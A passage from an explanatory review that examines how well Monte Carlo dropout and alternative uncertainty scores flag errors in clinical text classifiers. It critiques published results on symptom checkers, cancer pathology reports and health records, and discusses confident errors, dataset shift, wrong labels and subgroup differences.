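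They tested the method on sections of clinical notes, on transcriptions from four medical specialties, and on 100 radiotherapy cases with two types of treatment. None of these tasks involves a diagnosis. With plain BERT and the full training data, kernel dropout compared with standard MC dropout as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, kernel | Brier score, standard | Brier score, kernel |
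|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note sections | 0.752 | 0.765 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Transcriptions | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.133 | 0.108 |
| Radiotherapy | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.112 | 0.075 |

The Brier scores for the two four-class datasets are on a more flattering scale than the paper's formula gives, which helps explain why they look excellent for models that are wrong up to a third of the time. The formula adds up the squared differences over the classes, so a wrong prediction among four classes scores at least 0.5. With 35% of the transcriptions misclassified, the overall score could not be below 0.17. The reported 0.108 makes sense only if the software also divided by four.

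The comparison may also be unfair. The paper reports averages over five rounds of cross-validation, but kernel dropout's accuracies on the note sections match whole numbers of correct answers out of 51, the size of the dataset's test set (0.765 is 39 out of 51, for example). The accuracies for standard MC dropout do not, so the two sets of results may come from different procedures. The radiotherapy figures for BERT fit 18 and 19 correct answers out of 21, in which case the whole improvement is one patient.

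Azam and colleagues do not measure ranking separately, but they plot the probabilities of right and wrong predictions for one model, a BioBERT classifier trained on very few radiotherapy cases. Predictions above 0.8 were often right, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 were frequently wrong. This is the desired pattern, but the model's accuracy of 0.714 is consistent with 15 correct answers out of 21, so the plot may contain only six errors. They also do not plot an ordinary run, which might have shown the same pattern.

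When Azam and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if either of BioBERT's top two choices was right, its accuracy rose to 92% on the note sections and 76% on the transcriptions. In many of its mistakes, then, the correct label was its second choice. Showing clinicians both choices would help them correct such a mistake, even if the uncertainty score failed to flag it.

### Off-topic questions to a symptom checker

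A symptom checker also has to notice when a message does not describe a symptom. Aftab, Gautam and colleagues (2022) tested MC dropout for this in *Robust Intent Classification using Bayesian LSTM for Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*. They used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, to sort users' messages into 25 complaints, such as knee pain or blurry vision. They trained it on 5,661 messages and tested it on 1,000, using 100 passes and an unusually high dropout rate of 70%.

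The classifier labelled 99.4% of the test messages correctly. The entropy of its averaged probabilities, which has a maximum of 3.22 for 25 categories, averaged 0.098 for these messages and 2.025 for 1,000 questions on unrelated subjects. For a question about a microwave's warranty, it predicted "skin issue" with an entropy of 2.30. Asking users to rephrase when the entropy is high would avoid many absurd replies.

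The entropies of the two groups were not always far apart. A message about feeling strange in the morning and having vertigo had an entropy of 0.51, and the classifier correctly chose "feeling dizzy". The question "am i connected to wifi" had an entropy of 1.06, and the classifier chose "feeling cold". Aftab and colleagues compare the groups' averages and show both distributions, but they report neither an AUROC for separating the groups nor a false alarm rate at any threshold.

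They argue that the ordinary softmax score is unreliable for this task, but they did not test it. Questions about casinos and phone batteries share little vocabulary with descriptions of pain, so the softmax score from an ordinary run might have separated them too. A complaint missing from the list of 25 would be a much harder and more realistic test, because someone with a swollen ankle uses the same kind of language as someone with knee pain.

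The test did not cover the classifier's own mistakes. At 99.4% accuracy, the classifier made six errors, and the paper does not report their entropies. These errors would not be misdiagnoses, because the classifier only identifies the user's complaint. But confusing internal pain with stomach ache could still misdirect the conversation, and both messages would look like ordinary descriptions of symptoms.

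## Do cheaper or newer scores find errors better?

On texts that resemble its training data, a classifier's softmax score often finds errors about as well as MC dropout does, using roughly a twentieth of the computation. MC dropout has done best in general-language tests with every dropout layer active and, less certainly, on texts unlike the training data. Other methods rescale the raw scores, train several networks, or measure how far a note is from the training notes. Few studies have compared these methods with MC dropout on the same clinical texts, so some of the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

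### The softmax score from one run

In 2022, Holm and colleagues compared softmax with MC dropout on five general datasets of news articles, reviews and Wikipedia sentences. They removed the texts that each score rated least certain and measured macro F1 on the rest. The table shows their results for news articles on 20 topics, with a classifier built on BERT, 50 passes and a dropout rate of 0.5. Vote entropy is calculated from how often each topic ranks first across the passes.

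| Texts removed | Softmax | Averaged MC dropout | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.905 |
| 20% | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| 40% | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.970 |

Softmax gave the best result whenever texts were removed. On the other datasets, softmax and vote entropy were mostly close. The expected calibration errors of softmax and MC dropout differed by less than 0.01 on all five datasets. MC dropout's stochastic passes took 12 times as long as the ordinary run on the largest test set and about 270 times as long on the smallest.

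The weak result for averaged MC dropout is odd because only the last dropout layer was active, and Shelmanov and colleagues found that averaged confidence ranks texts almost exactly as softmax does in that setting. Holm and colleagues do not explain how they turned an averaged list of 20 probabilities into one score. The results are within 0.003 of those for another score in the study, the variance of the values in the final layer, so the rule used to rank the texts may explain the weak result.

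The study also gives little evidence about dropout in the rest of the network. Later tests with every dropout layer active have had mixed results. MC dropout did clearly better than softmax for ELECTRA, but softmax did better on four of six datasets in the UAT-LITE paper. On hospital and outpatient records, which method did better depended on the task and the formula.

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested both methods on familiar and unfamiliar text. They trained a multilingual BERT model to label sentences as simple or complex in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, and used 20 dropout passes. On held-out sentences from the same collection, no method was clearly best. Withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest softmax scores raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. Averaged confidence clearly beat softmax on only one of the nine measures, macro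 F1 after withholding 5% of predictions.

They then applied the model to Catalan and Spanish texts from other sources. All the scores became less useful, but averaged confidence and the entropy of the average held up better than most. This is encouraging for MC dropout, although a change of both language and source is a much larger shift than most hospitals would face. The paper's conclusion that MC dropout methods are consistently better under shift is too broad, because the paper also lists variance and mutual information, which come from the same passes, among the scores that vary too much to trust.

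Holm and colleagues found a similar advantage when they added random noise to the vectors representing the news articles. Softmax became highly overconfident, and MC dropout less so. But averaging dropout passes tends to lower confidence, which helps calibration whenever accuracy has dropped. The noise test measured only calibration, so it does not show that MC dropout was better at identifying the misclassified articles.

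### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects inflated confidence by dividing every raw score by the same positive number, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. In the psoriasis example, a temperature of 2 would undo the doubling of the raw scores and return the softmax score from 0.98 to 0.84. Developers choose the temperature using labelled texts held back from training, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood. The method needs no extra passes and does not change the network's weights.

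Dividing all the raw scores by the same number, called the temperature, keeps them in order, so the predicted disease never changes. The assigned billing codes can change if the probability cut-off isn't 0.5. For example, if the model assigns every code with a probability above 0.2, a temperature of 2 raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.25, which adds that code to the record.

With two outcomes, temperature scaling also keeps patients in the same order of confidence, because the higher probability depends only on the gap between the two raw scores, and the method divides every patient's gap by the same number. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the calibration of a model that predicts deaths without changing its AUROC for error detection or its risk-coverage curve.

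With more than two diagnoses, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence. Suppose the 24-disease classifier gives one patient 0.60 for psoriasis, 0.40 for impetigo and almost nothing for the rest. It gives another patient 0.70 for dengue and divides the remaining 0.30 equally among the other 23 diseases. The second prediction is more confident, but at a temperature of 2 its confidence falls to 0.24, because the 23 small probabilities all grow, while the first prediction's falls only to 0.55. Only a test on labelled cases can show which ranking finds errors better.

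In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) applied temperature scaling to a BERT model that selects the underlying cause of death from US death certificates. The public records contain codes instead of the doctors' own words, so the researchers converted the codes back into standard disease names, which made the inputs much tidier than clinical notes.

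On 100,000 certificates, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.014 to 0.011, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin grew from 0.31 to 0.42. Calibration improved above 0.9 confidence, where nearly all the predictions fell, and got worse at low and medium confidence. Popescu and colleagues accept this because they would send the less confident cases for manual review anyway. That is reasonable if the score only decides which certificates to review, but it could mislead a reviewer who also saw it.

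A single temperature for all predictions cannot correct the model's confidence separately for each cause of death. The model's accuracy was only 58% for deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth, which are rare in the data. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 99.0%, but its accuracies for the disease chapters are all lower and average about 97% when weighted by frequency. It does not report an AUROC for error detection or a comparison with MC dropout.

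### Ordinary scores on cancer reports

Cancer registries provide a large practical test of scores from a single run. Registrars read pathology reports and code each tumour's site, type and other features. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, trained networks to do this on reports from five US registries. They wanted 97% accuracy on the reports that the software coded itself, about the level that registrars reach, and tested four scores for choosing which reports to refer:

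- the highest probability, which is the softmax score when the network uses softmax;
- the difference between the two highest probabilities;
- the highest probability divided by the entropy;
- an estimated chance that the prediction is right, based on the probabilities that the network gave to right and wrong predictions on labelled reports.

The researchers set a threshold for each score on validation data and applied it to later reports from the same registries. All four scores met the target on all four coding tasks, but many reports had to be coded manually. The software automatically coded 40.3% of the reports for the tumour's precise location and 31.1% for its histological type, which has hundreds of codes.

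The two scores that compare probabilities generally did best, which is slightly surprising. The two highest probabilities differ by 0.05 in (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and by 0.25 in (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), so the second prediction counts as safer under the score that uses this difference. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, both predictions would be right half the time and the distinction would be useless. The advantage of these scores therefore suggests that the highest probability was not perfectly calibrated and that the other probabilities contained some information about errors.

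Peluso and colleagues also compared the scores with a deep abstaining classifier, which has an extra "abstain" class and a modified training loss. On 371,820 reports, with both methods at 98% accuracy, the best of the four scores let the software code the precise tumour location in 138,949 reports, against 134,152 for the abstaining classifier. The difference is only 1.3% of all reports, but the simpler, score-based method also covered more locations (132 of 312, against 108). Changing its target accuracy requires only a new threshold, whereas the abstaining classifier has to be retrained.

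The thresholds were less dependable on reports from California and New Mexico, which had supplied no training data. Among the scores that still reached 97%, the best one again referred fewer reports than the abstaining classifier did. But the researchers needed labels from the new registries to find out which scores met the target. A registry that has just started using the software would not have those labels, so it could not know whether its threshold met the target.

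Other studies of pathology reports got good results with fewer referrals. In *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports*, the software set aside cases with a softmax score below 0.9, which removed 14.8% of them. The micro F1, which pools the decisions for all cancer types, was then 0.987. The macro F1, which gives rare types the same weight as common ones, was 0.935, and accuracy was still low for a few types, including Kaposi sarcoma.

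Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports*, trained a network on reports from four registries to detect metastasis. Its recall was 0.894 on all reports and 0.969 on the 72.9% it kept after referring the most uncertain ones. If it referred reports with and without metastasis at the same rate, the referred reports contained about 79% of the missed cases, compared with about 27% expected from random referral. Without referral, a general-purpose language model had a recall of 0.824, compared with the network's 0.894.

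These results show how much referral can achieve without MC dropout, which they did not test. They also suggest a practical comparison. If MC dropout ranks errors better, it should let the software keep more reports at the same 97% accuracy.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. It averages their predictions, just as MC dropout averages its passes. Unlike dropout masks, the copies can learn different answers.

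In the earlier example, a fine-tuning run is equally likely to learn Kawasaki disease or scarlet fever. Five independently trained copies would all give the same diagnosis only 6% of the time, so an ensemble would nearly always reveal the uncertainty. Twenty dropout passes through one copy might all agree and therefore miss it.

Results from Sinha and colleagues suggest that this matters most for small clinical datasets. They trained copies of the same ordinary BERT classifier with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was 14 percentage points for smoking status, with 398 training records, and 0.2 points for medical abstracts, with 8,662 training texts. Copies that differ by as much as the smoking-status ones must disagree about many patients, and MC dropout on any one copy would miss that disagreement. The study averaged the copies' test results, not their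 predictions, so it does not show how well an ensemble would find errors.

Ensembles seem practical for a base-size BERT classifier and a small dataset, although Peluso and colleagues consider them practical only for small models because of the resources needed to train and store them. Hasan and colleagues needed about eleven minutes to fine-tune BioBERT, so training five copies would take under an hour. The trained ensemble would need five runs per note, a quarter of the computation of 20 dropout passes. Training five models on nine million outpatient visits would take much more computation.

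An ensemble needs less computation if its copies share most of the network. The 32 heads in the study by Wang and colleagues do this, but they all receive the same summary vector, so they cannot reveal an error in how the encoder represented the note. Another option is distillation, which trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's averaged probabilities. Prediction then takes no more computation than an ordinary run.

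*Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* covers both techniques for cancer pathology reports. It describes a source of error that more copies may not reveal. A report often discusses specimens from several organs, while its label names a single cancer site. If the registrar's reason for choosing that site is missing from the text, all the copies may predict the same wrong site with high confidence.

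DropConnect and a form of variational inference that learns an average and a spread for each weight both put the randomness directly into the weights of the classification layer. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, DropConnect had a lower ECE than the ordinary classifier in nine of 12 comparisons, against seven for MC dropout and six for variational inference. If a method had no effect and the comparisons were independent, it would have a lower ECE in at least nine of them about 7% of the time. Given this and the differences in training settings, DropConnect's lead is weak evidence of better calibration.

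### Distance from the training data

Density-based scores look at where a note lies in relation to the training notes. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which is calculated from the summary vector $h$ that the network passes to its classification layer:

$$U_{\text{MD}} = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average summary vector of the training notes with diagnosis $k$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how notes with the same diagnosis vary around their average. The formula gives the squared distance from a note to the nearest diagnosis average, measured relative to that variation. A difference of 1 adds much more to the distance in a direction where notes with the same diagnosis rarely differ by even 0.1 than in one where they often differ by 5.

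This score addresses a weakness of MC dropout, whose passes can agree even where there were no training data. If the summary vector is far from every diagnosis, the distance is large however high the softmax score is. But the distance still depends on the network, and it will be small if the network gives an unfamiliar disease almost the same summary vector as psoriasis.

Calculating the distance takes one ordinary run and a short calculation. Khallaf and Sharoff measured 5.8 seconds per round of testing, compared with 1.6 for softmax and 21.1 for MC dropout. The distance also requires the training notes, or at least averages calculated from them. For a base-size BERT model, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, which is easy to store but hard to estimate from a few hundred notes. The average for a disease with two training cases would also be unreliable.

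Khallaf and Sharoff describe the Mahalanobis distance as the most reliable and consistent score overall. Isolation forest also detects unusual vectors, by splitting the training vectors at random and treating a text as unusual if a few splits separate it from the others. It often had the best AUROC for error detection, but its results varied more between languages. Its AUROC was about 0.73 for Arabic, 0.74 for Russian and 0.67 for Hindi, so even this method ranked many errors as safer than correct predictions.

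On the Catalan and Spanish texts, the distance-based scores, which are designed to detect unfamiliar text, became unstable, and withholding the texts they flagged sometimes lowered F1. This is possibly because nearly every text was now far from the training data. The distance could still show that the source had changed, but it was a poor guide to which texts the model would misclassify. A hospital that received notes from a new clinic could have the same problem.

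Distance also misses ambiguity. A note about a cough and mild fever may closely resemble thousands of training notes and still fit ten codes. Hybrid scores therefore combine distance with doubt from the softmax score. The method that Khallaf and Sharoff tested, HUQ, ranks the texts by each score and then combines the two ranks. In its simplest form, such a combination is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha\, R_{\text{softmax}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{distance}}$$

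Each rank $R$ runs from 0 for the least uncertain text to 1 for the most uncertain, and $\alpha$ sets the ranks' relative weights. Using ranks avoids adding a probability to a distance on a different scale. But it also makes a patient's score depend on the other patients in the set, so a clinic would need to rank each new note against a fixed reference collection.

Averaging ranks can hide a strong warning. Suppose a child's note is farther from the training data than 99% of notes, but its softmax score makes it look safer than 80% of them. With equal weights, its combined rank is 0.595. If the two ranks were unrelated, about a third of all notes would rank higher, so a clinic that could review only the top 10% would miss it. Using the larger of the two ranks would catch it, but would also refer more notes that rank high on only one score.

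In the tests by Khallaf and Sharoff, the hybrid score was consistently good for ranking errors and choosing texts to withhold, but its calibration was much weaker. This matters little because the score is a rank and isn't meant to be read as a probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues developed a later version for medical texts, HUQ-2, which also combines distance from the training data with uncertainty from the classifier's probabilities.

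### Confidence from language models

Generative language models offer other ways to estimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* compares several of them on published case reports with seven possible diagnoses. Its own method uses a language model to simulate patients:

1. Start with a large set of guesses at the diagnosis.
2. For each guess, have the language model write a description of an invented patient with that disease.
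3. Convert the invented and real descriptions into vectors, and discard guesses whose descriptions are too different from the real one.
4. Repeat with a stricter limit. The final share of guesses for each disease, after weighting, is its probability.

The table shows averages over six models with seven to eight billion parameters.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC for error detection |
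|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 96.0% | 0.923 |
| Softmax score of the chosen answer | 46.4% | 0.760 |
| Probability stated by the model | 53.6% | 0.695 |
| Agreement across eight versions of the prompt | 52.0% | 0.694 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 76.7% | 0.584 |

Of the four simpler methods, agreement between repeated answers gave the best accuracy but was the worst at ranking errors. For one of the six models, its AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance. A model can repeat a mistake every time if the prompt is misleading or if it overlooks the same piece of evidence.

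The experiment's settings may have made this worse. The main results use a temperature of 0.2, which makes a language model's most likely answer appear much more often. If two possible answers had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1, the first would appear about 88% of the time at 0.2, and with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 it would appear 99.9% of the time. Many uncertain cases would then produce identical answers when sampled repeatedly.

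This result is a useful warning for MC dropout, which also relies on agreement between repeated runs of one model. It does not apply directly, because dropout changes the network's internal values, while repeated answers come from sampling words from an unchanged network's output probabilities.

The AUROC of 0.923 for simulated patients also needs some caution, because each method ranks its own errors and the simulation method made far fewer than the others. It also took 15 to 25 seconds per patient. Another classifier needed much less computation. It compared the vector of each case report with an average vector for each diagnosis, then applied temperature scaling. In a separate test with one language model, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.950, against 0.922 for simulated patients. It made only about 19 errors on roughly 535 cases, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is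 no sign that the simulation method found errors better.

The study did not include a fine-tuned encoder such as BioBERT. It still describes one, calibrated after training, as a strong and cheaper choice when there are plenty of labelled cases for the exact set of diagnoses.

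## Which errors does it miss?

MC dropout misses errors that the network repeats on every stochastic pass. The passes differ only in their dropout masks, so a fault in the training data, the learned weights or the text of the note can produce the same wrong diagnosis each time.

### When all the passes agree

Suppose a patient with mpox writes about a fever and itchy, fluid-filled blisters. The classifier chooses between psoriasis, chicken pox and dengue, as in cases A and B above, and its training data contain nothing about mpox. In this case C, a confident error could arise as follows:

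1. In the training texts, fever with blisters always meant chicken pox, so the network learned that association.
2. Training with dropout favoured weights that spread the association across many numbers.
3. Each pass removes about a tenth of those numbers, and the rest still point to chicken pox.
4. The softmax divides all the probability among the three listed diseases, so mpox gets none.

The protection that dropout gives to correct associations in training therefore protects wrong ones too. Suppose five passes give chicken pox probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97. Dengue gets 0.01 each time and psoriasis gets the rest. The scores are then:

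| Score | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Between-pass variance | 0 | 0.162 | 0.00005 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

All four scores are low for C, although its diagnosis is certainly wrong. More passes would not help, because the raw score for chicken pox exceeds the one for psoriasis by about 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 between passes. Even if the noise doubled, roughly one pass in 50,000 would favour psoriasis, also a wrong diagnosis.

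Separately trained networks can disagree even when the dropout passes of one network agree. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent networks, differing only in their random seeds, to predict deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III. The networks used medications, laboratory results and clinical notes. Their AUROCs were almost the same (mean 0.862, standard deviation 0.003), but their predicted risks for a single patient could differ by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

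That figure is the gap between the two most extreme of 200 copies, for one of the patients they disagreed on most, so typical disagreement is much smaller. But a hospital normally uses one copy, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which patients would have received a different result from another copy. The study did not test MC dropout, so it doesn't show how much of this disagreement could be detected by running one copy repeatedly with dropout.

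### Notes from another hospital

In *Class Imbalance in Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested how well a classifier handles text from a new source, using about two million pathology reports from seven US cancer registries. They trained a convolutional network, an older design, on six registries and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each registry in turn.

For tumour histology, micro F1 fell by up to 3.5% on the unseen registry, while macro F1 fell by up to 14.0%. For the tumour's precise location, micro F1 fell by up to 5.6% and macro F1 by up to 15.8%. Common cancers dominate micro F1, so registry staff who looked only at micro F1 might think the classifier had transferred well. The study did not measure uncertainty.

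The change can be larger when the training data come from one place. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a network that decides whether a report describes a cancer the registry must record. It was 98.6% accurate in Seattle, where its training reports came from. In Kentucky, it classified 18.3% of non-reportable reports as reportable and missed 1.0% of reportable ones, which works out to an accuracy of about 88%.

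The Kentucky figure depends heavily on the choice of test reports. The Seattle model itself had rejected about half of them, and the researchers used those rejections as labels, so the model could not be wrong on them. Many of the others reached the registry's staff because the Seattle model had accepted them, which made false alarms more common in that half. The mix of reports also changes over time. Kentucky replaced its filtering software in November 2023, and the share of reportable cases it receives has varied as laboratories join and leave.

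Sometimes the labels change more than the text does. *Toward structuring real-world data* trained a biomedical BERT model on cancer records from Oregon. The model's area under the precision-recall curve for histology, where 100 is perfect, fell from 87.2 in Oregon to 80.5 in Washington and 78.0 in other states. Manual analysis traced much of the drop to differences in how specifically registrars coded. For example, one registrar might enter "non-small cell lung cancer" where another enters its most common type, "adenocarcinoma".

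MC dropout has nothing to detect in such a case, because the words are familiar and the passes agree. The prediction may even be right about the patient. The same model also did worse on tumour stage in Washington, mainly because more cases there fell on the border between stages. Averaged confidence is more likely to catch those errors, because the model should split the probability between two stages in a borderline case.

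### How much does uncertainty rise on unfamiliar text?

The best-known early test is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained several kinds of network and tested them on increasingly altered data. The table shows expected calibration errors (ECEs) over 80 corrupted versions of a set of small photographs, for example with added blur. The last column gives the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

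| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| MC dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| MC dropout throughout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

MC dropout throughout the network was much better calibrated than softmax, but it still became unreliable on the worst images. Every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the data changed more. Dropout in the last layer alone gave no benefit in these tests, so it may not help the clinical systems that use it to save computation.

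Ovadia and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on messages from ten online discussion groups and tested it on messages from ten others, whose topics were not among its possible answers. Dropout throughout the network separated familiar from unfamiliar messages more clearly than softmax did. Dropout in the last layer alone produced more confident errors than softmax, especially on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble consistently had higher entropy on the new topics.

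Later work gives some idea of the size of the effect in transformers. In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) fine-tuned BERT models on English voice commands, Danish news and Finnish sentences, then used MC dropout on familiar and unfamiliar texts. The AUROC in the table measures how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar texts, not how well it finds errors. The last column assumes that a threshold flags 10% of familiar texts and that uncertainty is normally distributed with equal variance in both groups.

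| Language | Unfamiliar texts | AUROC | Unfamiliar texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Commands outside the known categories | 0.80 | 46% |
| Danish | Tweets | 0.86 | 60% |
| Finnish | Hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry | 0.64 | 22% |

Uncertainty rose, but a hospital using this threshold would miss 40% to 78% of the unfamiliar texts. The AUROCs also somewhat overstate performance, because the paper reports the best of several scores for each model. The English figure is particularly hard to interpret because that model had trained poorly and classified only 45% of familiar commands correctly.

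Even when uncertainty rises on new text, it may not show which predictions are wrong. For individual words in Danish, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the model's loss fell from 0.42 on news to 0.17 on tweets, and in Finnish it fell from 0.14 to 0.08. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may cause a pretrained model to lose features that would have raised its uncertainty. In some of their tests, more training data made uncertainty on unfamiliar text less informative.

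Hossain and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested BERT on sentence pairs from new kinds of sources, where MC dropout reduced its ECE from 0.056 to 0.033. But BERT was slightly more accurate on these pairs than on the familiar ones, so they were not a difficult test. Temperature scaling also did better than MC dropout, with an ECE of 0.021.

Other medical results are encouraging, but they come from other kinds of data or combine several methods. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that MC dropout flagged confident but error-prone predictions on chest X-rays, using a network trained on 137,593 images. The uncertainty also tracked how well models trained on different amounts of data generalised. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) reports fewer harmful, overconfident errors on medical exam questions, but it combines MC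 dropout with recalibration and a rule for withholding uncertain answers, so dropout may account for only part of the improvement.

These results are consistent with case C, which is dangerous because the text looks ordinary. A strange text can push the network into a region where small changes alter its answer, and the passes will then disagree.

### Unlisted and rare diseases

Messages from a new discussion group often contain new vocabulary, as do the off-topic questions that Aftab and colleagues gave their symptom checker. Tests on such text probably overstate how well MC dropout would flag mpox cases when the classifier was trained on chickenpox but not mpox. A better test would leave one disease out of the training data, then measure the classifier's uncertainty on notes from patients with that disease. The test would be harder if the omitted disease resembled one still in the training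 data.

Rare diseases can cause confident errors even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose 10,000 patients have the same symptoms, 9,900 from a common disease and 100 from a rare one. If the notes contain nothing that distinguishes the two, the best possible classifier gives the common disease a probability of 0.99 every time. It is right 99% of the time and has an ECE of zero, yet it misses all 100 patients with the rare disease. A clinic that reviewed only predictions below 0.95 would catch none of these errors.

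Better uncertainty estimates cannot solve this problem, because a confidence of 0.99 is correct for these notes. The clinic would need more information about the patients, or a rule to check for the rare disease whenever missing it would be dangerous enough to justify checking.

Other rare diseases would be recognisable if the network had seen enough examples. In the seven registries, the ten most common of 645 histology codes cover 62.8% of the reports, and 31 codes appear only once. If the only report with a given code is in the test set, the network cannot have learned that code and will probably predict a common cancer whose reports have similar wording.

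Hands and colleagues found the same pattern in their Kentucky-trained model. It missed about one in 10,000 reports for breast cancer and one in 2,000 for lung cancer, while its highest miss rates were for rare sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum. They did not measure whether the missed reports had higher uncertainty. De Angeli and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble of 12 networks improved performance on unseen registries, but most of the gain came from common cancers. Macro F1 was better when each network specialised in a different group of cancers before training on all the reports.

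### Missing findings and misread words

A note can omit the finding that decides the diagnosis, as in Ahmed's description of psoriasis without the scales. Training texts about psoriasis probably mention scales in most cases, so a network may treat their absence as evidence against psoriasis. Removing values inside the network through dropout cannot supply a symptom that the patient forgot to mention. The confidence averaged across dropout runs would fall only if the training data had included enough psoriasis patients who did not mention scales.

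Monte Carlo dropout can also miss negation errors, even though the decisive word is in the text. "No evidence of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia", and a classifier that learned to rely on this word may ignore the "no". If the network connects the two words through a single attention weight, a dropout rate of 0.1 will remove that connection in about two of 20 passes, and the predictions may disagree. But if it never learned the connection, all 20 passes can give the same wrong answer.

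Hossain and colleagues describe a similar failure on HANS, a general-language dataset that tests whether models rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The main errors were overconfident predictions that one sentence followed from another. They also report results for medical exam questions that contain negation, but their model barely beat guessing on the exam as a whole, so those results are weak evidence about clinical notes. No known study tests MC dropout on negated findings in hospital records.

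Monte Carlo dropout can miss errors caused by ambiguous abbreviations. In neurology notes, "MS" usually means multiple sclerosis, but a cardiologist may use it for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A classifier trained mostly on neurology notes could read every "MS" as multiple sclerosis, with little disagreement between dropout passes.

Dusenberry and colleagues measured uncertainty about individual words with a different Bayesian method, which learns a separate spread for each word's vector. "No" was among the ten least uncertain words in the clinical notes. The ten most uncertain were all much rarer and included "ht", which can stand for height or hypertension. A learned spread can therefore reflect how often a word appears in the training data. MC dropout has no such direct link to word frequency because it uses the same dropout rate for every word. Neither method can detect when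 "no" matters more in one sentence than in another.

### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong in a consistent direction, as in the Kentucky registry, where a single specialist reads each report quickly and gives priority to not missing a cancer. Hands and colleagues drew 600 reports from their test set, half labeled positive and half negative. Two other specialists read each report in full without seeing its label, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged only 39.8% of the reports positive, so at least 61 of the 300 positive labels, or one in five, were wrong.

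A network trained on such labels also learns to be overcautious, and testing it against the same labels hides its errors, as in the earlier dengue example.

Wrong labels can also make a good uncertainty score look bad. About half of the test set had unchecked negative labels from the Seattle model. The Kentucky model disagreed with 4.6% of these labels, and each disagreement counted as an error even if the Kentucky model was right. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.90 for real errors, but half of the counted errors are correct predictions with wrong labels. If those predictions look as certain as other correct ones, the measured AUROC will be 0.70.

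### Does it protect all patients equally?

No study seems to have compared how well MC dropout finds errors in clinical text across patient groups, such as women and men. Dusenberry and colleagues came closest, in a study of health records. Uncertainty rose steadily with age and was slightly higher for women than for men, and death rates followed the same pattern. Among 200 copies of the model trained with different random seeds, those that predicted deaths better for men tended to predict them less well for women (correlation −0.44). The random seed can therefore affect which patients a model's predictions are most accurate for, even when its overall performance hardly changes.

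These results show which patients get higher uncertainty, but not whether the score finds errors equally well in each group. A score can have a good overall AUROC and still do no better than chance within every group. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of 1,000 younger patients and 30% of 1,000 older ones, and gives every younger patient an uncertainty of 0.1 and every older patient 0.3. The overall AUROC for error detection is 0.72, but within each age group it is 0.5, because everyone in the group has the same score. If a clinic reviewed up to 1,000 of the most uncertain cases, it would review only older patients and miss all 50 errors among the younger ones.

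Some evidence on medical subgroups comes from images. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on lymph node images from the Netherlands and tested them on images from Sweden. The AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.98 for the common ductal type of breast cancer but about 0.90 for the rarer lobular type. Across their experiments, uncertainty methods missed between 10% and 30% of wrong predictions, and deep ensembles did best overall.

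A hospital could check its own classifier by calculating the AUROC for error detection for each group, although the smallest groups might contain too few errors for a useful result.

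## How should the scores decide which cases a clinician sees?

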